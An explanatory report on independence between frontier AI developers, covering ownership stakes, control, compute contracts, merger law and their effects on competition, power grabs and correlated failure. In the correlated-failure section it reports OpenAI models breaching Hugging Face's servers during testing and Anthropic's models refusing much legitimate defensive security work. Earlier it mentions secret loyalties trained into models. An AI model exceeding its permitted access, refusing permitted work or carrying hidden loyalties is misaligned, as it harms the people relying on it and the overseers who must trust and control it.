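# What independence between frontier AI developers means for competition, checks on power and safety

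## What a frontier developer is and how two of them can be tied

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Few organisations can do this, because it takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. As of December 2026, most frontier developers are companies in the United States or China, with one serious contender in Europe.

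People count frontier developers to judge how competitive the AI market is, how hard a power grab would be, and how likely it is that every AI system fails in the same way. In a power grab, one person or a small group uses AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) used the number of projects to assess competition and checks on power. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, and some policy plans would merge all Western work on it into one project. Forethought argued that rival projects must sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, so more of the world gets to use advanced AI. Rivals also have the skill and the motive to expose each other's malpractice. That matters most for secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions trained into an AI system to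 serve a particular person or group. With only one project, few outsiders would know enough to find a secret loyalty. But rivals also race each other, and a company in a race may skimp on safety. Forethought's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

The third question rests on the same reasoning as keeping a backup generator. If one developer's models go wrong, another's may still work and help contain the damage.

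All of this assumes that the developers are meaningfully separate. Forethought described a world with several projects as having more independent centres of power, each partly entangled with the US government. It also pointed out that there is only one President. If one person could command every project, having several would offer little more protection than having one.

### The leading developers in December 2026

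Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. American developers lead the index. According to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 17 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points.

Arena, a website where people vote blind on models' answers, gives a different order. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, had Google first, Meta's Muse Wonder fourth and Anthropic's best model seventh in the week of 16 to 22 November. Only 24 points separated first place from seventh, and the votes measure what users like rather than ability. Still, Meta is hard to leave off the list. The fifth American company is xAI, which trains the Grok models.

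China has more developers than its place in the rankings suggests. In the October edition of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points, against 58 for the leader at the time, Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 each got 32. Alibaba (Qwen) and Tencent (Hy4) compete in the same group. Kimi K3.1 Pro still had the best score of any model on one of the nine evaluations, a test of agents working in a computer terminal.

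Europe has Mistral, in Paris. In late October it released the weights of Mistral Large 4 (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone can download and run it. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that it scored 41% on that same terminal test by Mistral's own figures, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The headline of Saillofest (2026), *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, put France third in the world behind the United States and China, but the article called Mistral's publicity spectacular and the technical side somewhat less so.

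The number of frontier developers depends on how they are counted. Counting only companies within a few points of the leader gives three or four, all American, while counting every company named above gives eleven. Another possible measure is whether a company has a frontier safety framework, a document on how it plans to manage the risks of more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025.

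### Where the law draws the line

Legislators define frontier developers with numbers because companies could not tell whether a phrase like "at or near the highest capability of the day" covered them. Under the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of a law that California enacted in September 2025, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, "together with its affiliates", had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to large frontier developers.

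The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended form that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same wording on affiliates. The differences are minor. New York exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models with some link to the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

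In both laws an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. A lab that earns $40 million a year is a large frontier developer if a company with billions in revenue controls it. If that company owns 30% of the lab but does not control it, the lab falls far short of the revenue threshold. Neither law's list of definitions explains what control is, so it is arguable whether a 30% shareholder with a board seat has it.

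Affiliated labs' revenues are added together, so two labs under one parent, each with $300 million in revenue, both count as large. They remain two frontier developers, each with its own duties. New York goes a little further. Its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies acting together could perhaps count as one. The same definition covers only nongovernmental organisations, so a government-run project of the kind Forethought discussed appears to fall outside it.

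New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone with an interest of 5% or more, but the threshold is 50% if the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange. An investor with a 10% stake in each of two private developers would appear in both filings, but would no longer be listed in either if both companies went public.

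These definitions do not cover other ties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That leaves out a cloud company even if several frontier developers depend on its machines. Developers also often use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, but the statutes do not list the compute used to train the other model among what counts toward the compute threshold.

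The threshold does not match the rankings either. Mistral told Nolan that it trained Large 4 on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France. If a modern AI chip draws about 2 kilowatts with its share of cooling and networking, performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of its time on useful work, such a cluster would need around eight months to reach 10^26 operations. Those inputs are rough and the answer could be off by a factor of two, but Mistral, Europe's leading developer, may well be close to the threshold, on either side. California's legislators expected such mismatches to develop, and SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

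### Five kinds of independence

Control and revenue are enough to decide who must file paperwork. Assessing what independence means for competition, checks on power and safety requires more, because two developers can be separate, or tied, in at least five ways.

- Ownership: two developers are separate if neither has a financial interest in the other (a right to share in its profits, with or without votes) and no outsider has a large one in both. Google and Anthropic are tied, since Google has put billions of dollars into Anthropic.
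- Decision-making: they are separate if nobody has control of both, where control is the power to decide what a company does. Google and Anthropic are separate here, with different managements selling rival models.
- Compute supply: they are separate if neither relies on the other, or on the same third party, for chips and data centres. Anthropic runs partly on Google's chips, while Mistral trained Large 4 on its own cluster.
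- Technical lineage: this is what a model inherits from others, including training data, outputs or weights of earlier models, methods and staff. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and they presumably brought a good deal of know-how with them.
- Legal jurisdiction: they are separate if no one government can compel both. Washington can give orders to OpenAI and Anthropic alike, and has much less hold over a company in Paris.

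Two developers can be independent in some ways and tied in others. Google's and Anthropic's managers make separate decisions, but the two companies share a financial interest, a compute supply and a government. Meta and Mistral have different owners, data centres and home governments, but they are connected through two of Mistral's founders, who used to work at Meta. That link is more than three years old and may be weak by now.

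Which pair is more independent? The question has no answer until someone names the thing they are supposed to be independent of.

### Independent with respect to what

In statistics, two events are independent when the chance that both happen is the product of their separate chances. If you toss two fair coins, for example, each lands tails half the time and neither toss affects the other, so both land tails a quarter of the time (½ × ½ = ¼).

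Now suppose that in one round out of ten, someone turns both coins to tails. Each coin now shows tails in 55% of rounds, the one round in ten plus half of the other nine. Independent coins with that rate would both show tails in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of rounds. These two both show tails in 32.5%, which is the 10% of rounds when someone turns them plus a quarter of the remaining 90%. The coins are correlated, meaning they come up tails together more often than their separate rates predict. When the "tails" are breakdowns in AI models, this is called correlated failure. The person turning the coins is a common cause, one event or actor that can make several things fail or yield at once.

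An excess of two percentage points looks harmless because tails are so common, but the failures that people worry about are rare. If each coin is weighted to land tails one time in 100 and the hand acts one time in 1,000, both coins show tails in about 11 rounds out of 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 without the hand. The hand accounts for nearly all of those 11. Adding a third coin barely lowers the chance that every coin shows tails, since the hand can turn that one over too.

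The coins are independent with respect to the toss but not with respect to the hand. Similarly, two developers are independent with respect to a cause if the cause acting on one does not make it more likely to act on the other.

A record of independent behavior is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Someone who watched the coins only in rounds when the hand stayed still would see two perfectly independent coins. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks, as Nolan reported. Watching Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely for years would not have helped anyone predict this. The directive applied to only one company, so two developers did not yield together, but the government that issued it has authority over the other American developers too. An order from Washington to Anthropic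 does not make a similar order to Mistral much more likely, so those two are close to independent with respect to that cause.

Another example, with a different cause, came a month later. During testing, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Hugging Face's team turned to Anthropic's models for help with the response, but the models refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. Closed models can refuse defensive security work because it resembles an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate managements and compete hard, but that did not give the defenders a working backup, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai that had different restrictions.

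When one developer raises its prices or lets its product get worse, the others can follow or take its customers. A tie between developers matters for competition if it would lead them to follow. A shared owner or a shared supplier of compute might do that, but a shared flaw in training data hardly matters here.

For a power grab, the question is how much more likely someone who gains control of one developer, through an order, a purchase, a threat or a secret loyalty, is to gain control of the others. The main ties to look for are a government with authority over all of them, or a company that could cut off several developers' compute.

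Two developers' failures are correlated to the extent that one's models are more likely to fail when the other's have just failed. The main suspected causes are shared training data, shared methods and distillation from the same models. Two companies can share all of these even if they have no owner, supplier or government in common.

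## Ownership and control: how a stake in a rival affects competition

Two developers compete when different people decide what each one sells and at what price, and when each gains by taking customers from the other. The threat of losing customers holds prices down and gives both companies a reason to improve their models. An owner who collected both companies' profits would care much less which one a customer picked.

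A full merger ends competition between the two companies. A partial stake is harder to judge, because it can bring a financial interest, control or both. The standard framework for separating the two is O'Brien and Salop's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). In their model, a financial interest changes how the investor runs its own business, and control changes how the other company behaves.

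### A stake without votes

Suppose company A owns a share b of its rival B, and the shares carry no votes. Economists call this a silent stake. A's owners receive all of A's profit and a fraction b of B's, so if A's managers work for their owners, they set A's prices to make this sum as large as possible:

A's profit + b × B's profit

Now A raises its prices and loses 100 customers. Thirty of them go to B, and the other 70 go elsewhere or stop buying. Each customer who switches to B brings it $10 of profit, so B gains $300. A gets none of that money if it has no stake in B, and $30 if it has a silent 10% stake. After a full merger, A's owners would get the whole $300.

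The $30 from A's stake in B changes A's decision only when the price rise would otherwise lose A less than $30. Suppose it would lose A $20 before counting the stake, because the extra money from the remaining customers doesn't quite cover the loss of the 100 who left. Without the stake, A would leave its prices alone, but the $30 puts it $10 ahead, so it raises them. A merged company would keep all $300 of B's gain, so it would go through with any price rise that cost A less than $300.

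B's managers want the same things as before, because they have no share in A's profit and take no orders from A. They may still charge a little more, since A's higher prices make that easier.

The stake matters more when A and B sell close substitutes. If 60 of the 100 customers went to B, every figure would double. Few developers make models near the top of the rankings, so a demanding customer who leaves one has few alternatives.

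### Control without most of the profits

Now suppose that A also decides what B does, though it still owns only 10% of B. A will set B's prices, too, to maximise A's profit plus b times B's. Dividing that sum by b does not change which prices are best, so B behaves as if it were maximising

B's profit + (1/b) × A's profit

With a 10% stake, 1/b is 10. B treats a dollar of A's profit like ten dollars of its own.

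Suppose B has 1,000 customers and earns $10 on each. A price rise of 50 cents would drive away 100 of them, and 30 of those would go to A, which also earns $10 per customer. B would lose $1,000 on the customers who left and gain $450 from the 900 who stayed, leaving it $550 worse off. An independent B would not raise its price, and neither would a merged company, since A's gain of $300 doesn't cover B's loss. But if A controls B and owns a tenth of it, A bears only $55 of the loss and collects the full $300. A orders the price rise and is $245 better off, while B's other shareholders lose $495.

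Control with a small stake can therefore be worse for customers than a merger. In the extreme case, A would do best if B stopped selling. A larger controlling stake reduces the harm, because A then bears more of the damage it does to B. The weight on A's profit relative to B's falls from 10 at a 10% stake to 4 at 25%, 2 at 50% and 1 at 100%, which is a merger. A silent stake, by contrast, does more harm as it grows.

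Company law rules out the most blatant ways for a company with a 10% stake in a rival, B, to make B compete less. B's directors owe duties to all its shareholders, and the owners of the other 90% could sue. Subtler interference, such as getting B not to launch a product, would be hard to prove.

Economists can turn these effects into a count of competitors. Their standard index of concentration is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of competitors. Four developers with 25% each have an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, which gives 4 effective competitors. For each pair of tied companies, a modified version of the index, which grew out of Salop and O'Brien's work, adds the product of their market shares multiplied by the sum of the weights they put on each other's profit. If A holds a silent 10% stake in B, A's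 weight is 0.1 and B's is zero, which adds 0.1 × 25 × 25 = 62.5. The index rises to 2,562.5, which gives 3.9 effective competitors.

| Tie between A and B | A's gain when 30 of its customers move to B | Weight of A's profit in B's decisions | Effective number of competitors, from four equal ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Silent 10% stake | $30 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Full merger | $300 | 1 | 2.7 |
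| 10% stake with control | $30 | 10 | 1.1 |

The last figure should not be taken literally, because the index treats market shares as fixed. If B worked for A's benefit, it would soon lose customers to the other two developers. The gap between the second and fourth rows is still very large, even though the investor owns 10% in both.

### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with two of its competitors among its shareholders. Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to figures from the final prospectus reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both companies hold only Class N shares, which have no votes and otherwise differ from the Class A shares sold to the public only in conversion, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Control stays with the co-founders and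 a trust that elects most of the board.

Google is therefore close to the silent case. If 30 customers left Google's Gemini for Claude and brought Anthropic $300 of profit, Google's share of that profit would be about $40. Amazon, which sells its own Nova models, would get about $44. If Google and Anthropic were two of four equal developers, Google's stake would lower the effective number of competitors from 4 to about 3.87.

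Google also earns a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud, as Amazon and Microsoft do through theirs. Lichtenberg reported that sales through these cloud companies brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% three years earlier. As an invented example, suppose a customer drops Gemini and pays Anthropic $50 through Google's cloud, Google's fee is 10%, and Anthropic makes $10 of profit on the sale. Google then gets $5 from the fee and $1.34 from its shares in Anthropic. The fee, which a list of shareholders would not show, can easily outweigh the return on shares because it comes out of the whole sale, while the shares earn only part of the profit.

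Class N shares carry no votes while a partner holds them, but they generally convert to voting Class A shares when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Google sold its block to another AI company, that company could vote, though the founders would still hold a majority of the votes.

Amazon's financial interest could also grow substantially. It holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted all of them, and its share of the $300 would then be about $71. A cap on its stake limits how much it can convert, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the IPO.

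A shareholder without votes can also have influence through a contract. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. That gives Google some leverage, but it would hardly weaken competition, because Anthropic has to sell more to meet a revenue target, including to customers Google wants for Gemini.

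### Who owns OpenAI

After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, had 26%. Of the two, only the Foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard (2026) pointed out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*.

Both percentages should be lower by now. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Issuing that many shares would shrink every older holding by about an eighth, leaving Microsoft and the Foundation with about 23% each, and OpenAI expected more investors to join. Amazon ended up with roughly 5%, according to a Financial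 Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

So the Foundation controls OpenAI with perhaps a quarter of the profits. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In the worked example, control with a small share of the profits did a lot of damage only because A had a competing business to favour. If the Foundation has no stake in a rival, the model gives no reason to worry about how it uses its control.

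Microsoft competes with OpenAI. It trains its own models and sells AI services to many of the companies that OpenAI wants as customers, so it matters a great deal whether Microsoft controls OpenAI.

### The British decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, spent 15 months on that question before issuing its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), in March.

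British merger law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, meaning outright legal control. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a controlling interest. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The CMA can review a deal when the buyer reaches any of these levels or moves up from one to another, if the companies are big enough in the UK.

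Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since first investing in 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether that influence had since grown into de facto control. The CMA opened the case in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Microsoft learned of the firing less than an hour before it was announced. It then said it had hired Altman and would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. Most of the staff had already threatened to leave for Microsoft.

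The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But OpenAI's staff and executives had also put pressure on the board, and the CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its offer of jobs gave it power that would not have appeared in any shareholder agreement.

Other evidence was mixed. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. That looks like OpenAI giving weight to Microsoft's profit, but the CMA redacted much of the surrounding evidence for confidentiality, and the published text does not establish why the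 plan failed. Evidence of OpenAI's independence included its deal with Apple, its new investors and its other sources of compute. Microsoft also pointed out that OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers.

The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy, which put the partnership outside the CMA's jurisdiction. The CMA therefore did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said that its decision did not mean there were no concerns.

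### What merger law misses

In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate, because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed. In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, ten times its first investment. The CMA again chose not to investigate, because it judged that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had probably not changed.

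The British test is based on steps up in control, but an investor's financial interest can grow greatly without one. In Salop and O'Brien's terms, the test covers changes in how B behaves, so it does not cover the effect of a silent stake in B on how A behaves.

American law is broader as written. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers partial purchases of a company's stock that may substantially reduce competition, whether or not the buyer gains control. But it exempts stock bought "solely for investment", and courts and agencies have generally been lenient with passive stakes in rivals. Non-voting shares fit that exemption most naturally, although the worked example shows that they still give the investor a reason to compete less hard.

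In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic to hand over information on their AI partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the resulting FTC staff report, found that the cloud companies had significant equity in the developers and some rights to share in their revenue. To varying degrees they also had consultation rights, exclusivity rights and ways to influence the developers, potentially including board seats. The agreements left open the possibility of a cloud company buying its partner outright.

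FTC staff also warned that the cloud companies could see technical and business details that other competitors could not, such as customer usage and revenue, and might use them to build rival products. Anthropic warned its own investors that the clouds have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", as Lichtenberg reported. Such knowledge can also make it easier for companies to keep prices high without agreeing to do so, since each can quickly see if another undercuts it. A stake can reinforce this, because a company that starts a price war against a rival it partly owns bears some of the rival's losses.

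The FTC staff said they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis, so the American study, like the British case, ended without a finding on whether the stakes harm competition. In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns possible harms to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in that investigation (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began studying the partnerships, said in the week of Anthropic's IPO that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

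### Investors with stakes in both companies

Amazon now owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and about 5% of OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both have stakes in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. So the two leading developers in the Artificial Analysis index share at least three large corporate investors.

Google runs Gemini, so it can act on its financial interest in Anthropic by competing less hard, even without any voting rights in Anthropic. Amazon doesn't run OpenAI or Anthropic, so its holdings can soften competition between those two only if it has influence over at least one of them.

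If Amazon did control Anthropic, the effect on competition would be substantial. A dollar of Anthropic's profit is worth 14.6 cents to Amazon, and a dollar of OpenAI's profit is worth 5 cents. Amazon would therefore have Anthropic treat each dollar of OpenAI's profit as worth about 34 cents of its own (5 ÷ 14.6). Without votes, Amazon has no direct way to impose this.

The CMA found that Microsoft did have a high degree of influence over OpenAI, but Microsoft's stake in Anthropic gives it a weaker incentive to soften competition between the two. Google took about $10 billion of the $26 billion private sale, so Microsoft bought at most $16 billion, or about 1% of Anthropic at its $1.5 trillion valuation. With roughly 23% of OpenAI and 1% of Anthropic, Microsoft would want OpenAI to value a dollar of Anthropic's profit at about 4 cents of its own. Any earlier investment in Anthropic would raise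 that figure. Microsoft's own AI business gives it a much stronger reason to hold OpenAI back.

### Would these rivals exist without the money?

Defenders of the investments can reply that the money created competition. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and few investors were willing to risk so much on companies with little revenue. The CMA accepted part of this argument, writing that partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and help them bring models to market faster and more widely, but that an established company can also use them to suppress a threat.

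The effect of a silent stake on competition depends on whether the developer could have raised the money elsewhere. Suppose there are three equal developers and a silent 10% stake pays for a fourth. If nobody else would have paid, the stake raises the effective number of competitors from 3 to 3.9 on the index from the worked example. If the fourth developer could have found the money elsewhere, the stake lowers the number from 4 to 3.9. The possible gain is far larger than the possible loss, so even a modest chance that nobody else would have paid is enough to justify a silent stake. It would not justify control, because four developers with one controlling another through a 10% stake score worse on the index than three independent ones.

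It is not obvious who else would have funded AI developers in their early years. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, when the company had little to sell. By October 2024, OpenAI could raise $6.6 billion from investors including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Both companies can now raise large sums from investors who don't sell competing models. The need for funding is still a good argument for the early investments, and it may be one for investments in smaller developers, but it is a weak defence of Google's latest $10 billion investment.

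Even so, stakes from earlier years remain after the need for them has passed. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion before the IPO. At the IPO price, Amazon's holding was worth about $161 billion and Google's, including its new shares, about $147 billion. Neither company has to sell, and each keeps the incentive that comes with its shares for as long as it holds them.

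### Do managers act on these incentives?

Salop and O'Brien's model assumes that managers maximise their owners' total profit, including profit from stakes in rivals, but real managers may not. A manager who sets Gemini's price probably has targets for its revenue and users, and may never think about Anthropic's profits. Alphabet is worth trillions of dollars, so even a $147 billion holding is a small part of its value.

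Economists have studied this question with data from other industries. The best-known study looked at airlines whose largest shareholders were the same investment funds, and concluded that the shared ownership had raised fares. O'Brien (2019), who had helped devise the model that such studies rely on, was unconvinced. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, he argued that the empirical work was poorly connected to the theory and that economists did not really know how ownership turns into control. *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), a set of slides from the same debate, similarly says that the theory is well understood but that nobody knows very well how to measure control.

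These doubts apply less to AI. An investment fund has to persuade an airline's managers to compete less, and it is unclear how it would do so. Google owns the stake and employs the people who decide how hard to push Gemini, so it controls those decisions directly. It is still unclear whether senior executives consider the stake when making them.

In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the tech journalist M.G. Siegler (2026) described the big companies' investments as clear hedges on their own AI work. A hedge pays off when the company's own product loses, which reduces the damage to the company. The silent stake in the model has this effect whether or not anyone at the company intends to compete less hard.

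If Google's stake in Anthropic did affect its behaviour, the effect would be hard to see from outside. Google might forgo a price cut, or its sales team might put less effort into customers who were leaning towards Claude. Gemini's place near the top of the rankings shows that Google still competes seriously, but not how much harder it would compete without the stake.

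## Compute supply: what it means to depend on a rival's computers

Google also sells Anthropic much of the compute that Claude runs on. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but a supplier can hold a customer back without votes by raising the price, delivering late or keeping the newest chips for its own models. How much that matters depends on how many other suppliers the customer could turn to, and that number falls sharply along the supply chain from data centres back to chip factories.

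### From the data centre to the chip factory

A data centre is a building with a very large supply of electricity and cooling. Dozens of companies build them, including bitcoin miners such as TeraWulf that have turned to AI, and finding a builder is easier than finding the power.

Cloud companies rent out the chips in their data centres. The biggest suppliers to American frontier developers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and SpaceX joined them in 2026. Anthropic rents from all four. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft, and days later signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, so it shares at least two cloud providers with Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI mostly use their own data centres, as Mistral did when it trained Large 4.

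Far fewer companies design the chips. Most developers use Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and AMD sells a rival line. Google and Amazon design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into working chips and does similar work on a chip for OpenAI, so a developer that leaves Nvidia may end up sharing Broadcom as a supplier instead.

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of these chips, whoever designed them. It prints the finest layers with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The fast memory that sits beside each processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. China has a partly separate supply chain, in which SMIC in Shanghai makes Huawei's AI chips on older ASML machines. These chips are fewer and less advanced, and Chinese developers still want to buy Nvidia's chips when export rules allow it.

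### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has published more about its suppliers than other developers have, because it had to disclose them to investors before its IPO. Its 10 November filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, most of it for compute and some running until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The terms below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from Sean's (2026) summary of the 2 November version of the prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, in the newsletter Second Order.

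| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it; it also pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft is in breach, or cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
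| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The first three amounts are minimums and the last is a maximum, so adding them up would be misleading. Google's minimum had been $114.5 billion in the first public filing, a week earlier, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Google's minimum also leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031.

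SpaceX has owned the rival developer xAI since February 2026. Its computing deal with Anthropic began in May at $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the companies had enlarged the deal, with payments rising to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that $120.5 billion is a spending ceiling, which the parties can reduce or cancel under certain conditions.

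According to the October filing, as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), the non-cancellable periods of the two SpaceX agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either side may cancel on 90 days' written notice. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, the first agreement would end between 1 April and 1 May 2027, and the second between 30 May and 29 June. These are ranges because the filing gives only the months.

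Google rents from SpaceX too. It pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, and described this as bridge capacity to meet demand for its business version of Gemini, The Next Web reported. After 31 December 2026, either side may give 90 days' notice to end the deal, according to Verdict. SpaceX could therefore take capacity away from two of the three leading developers in the same spring.

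### Higher rents and second place in the queue

A supplier that also sells models gains in two ways when it raises a competitor's rent. It collects the extra money, and if the competitor passes on the cost, some customers switch to the supplier's own model. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could cancel its contract with Anthropic and offer a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the cancellation clause works in both directions, because SpaceX's income would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reported the exchange.

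Doubling the $3.1 billion monthly rent would cost Anthropic an extra $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. It already faced a milder version of this in the third quarter, when it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it told investors cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. Its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Charges of $2.0 billion for matching donations also contributed to the loss.

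According to Fortune's (2026) figures for SpaceX's original contracts with its two big tenants, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month for each GPU, and Google agreed a few weeks later to pay about $8,360. Some of the gap probably reflects different chips, since Anthropic's share included Colossus 1, an older SpaceX site in Memphis with a mixture of Nvidia generations. Still, Anthropic's original bill would have been $2.7 billion a month at Google's rate, so Palihapitiya's "two to three times" is plausible.

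A supplier can also favour its own models without changing its prices. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents computing capacity, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus that Simon Willison (2026) posted in May. Musk said that month that Anthropic's lease was short "because we might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

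Renting out compute can also make its owner a weaker competitor. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from these rentals, and that Musk has sidelined some of its own projects, such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine. If leasing chips pays better than training models on them, xAI may compete less hard. Customers would have one fewer serious alternative, and regulators would have no merger to review.

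### What a landlord can see

Cloud suppliers can learn about a tenant's compute needs, prices and sales. Forlini reported that Anthropic also disclosed this risk to investors. Even if a cloud company encrypts a tenant's data and keeps its own engineers away from it, the company can hardly avoid knowing how many chips the tenant uses and for how long, because it has to bill for them.

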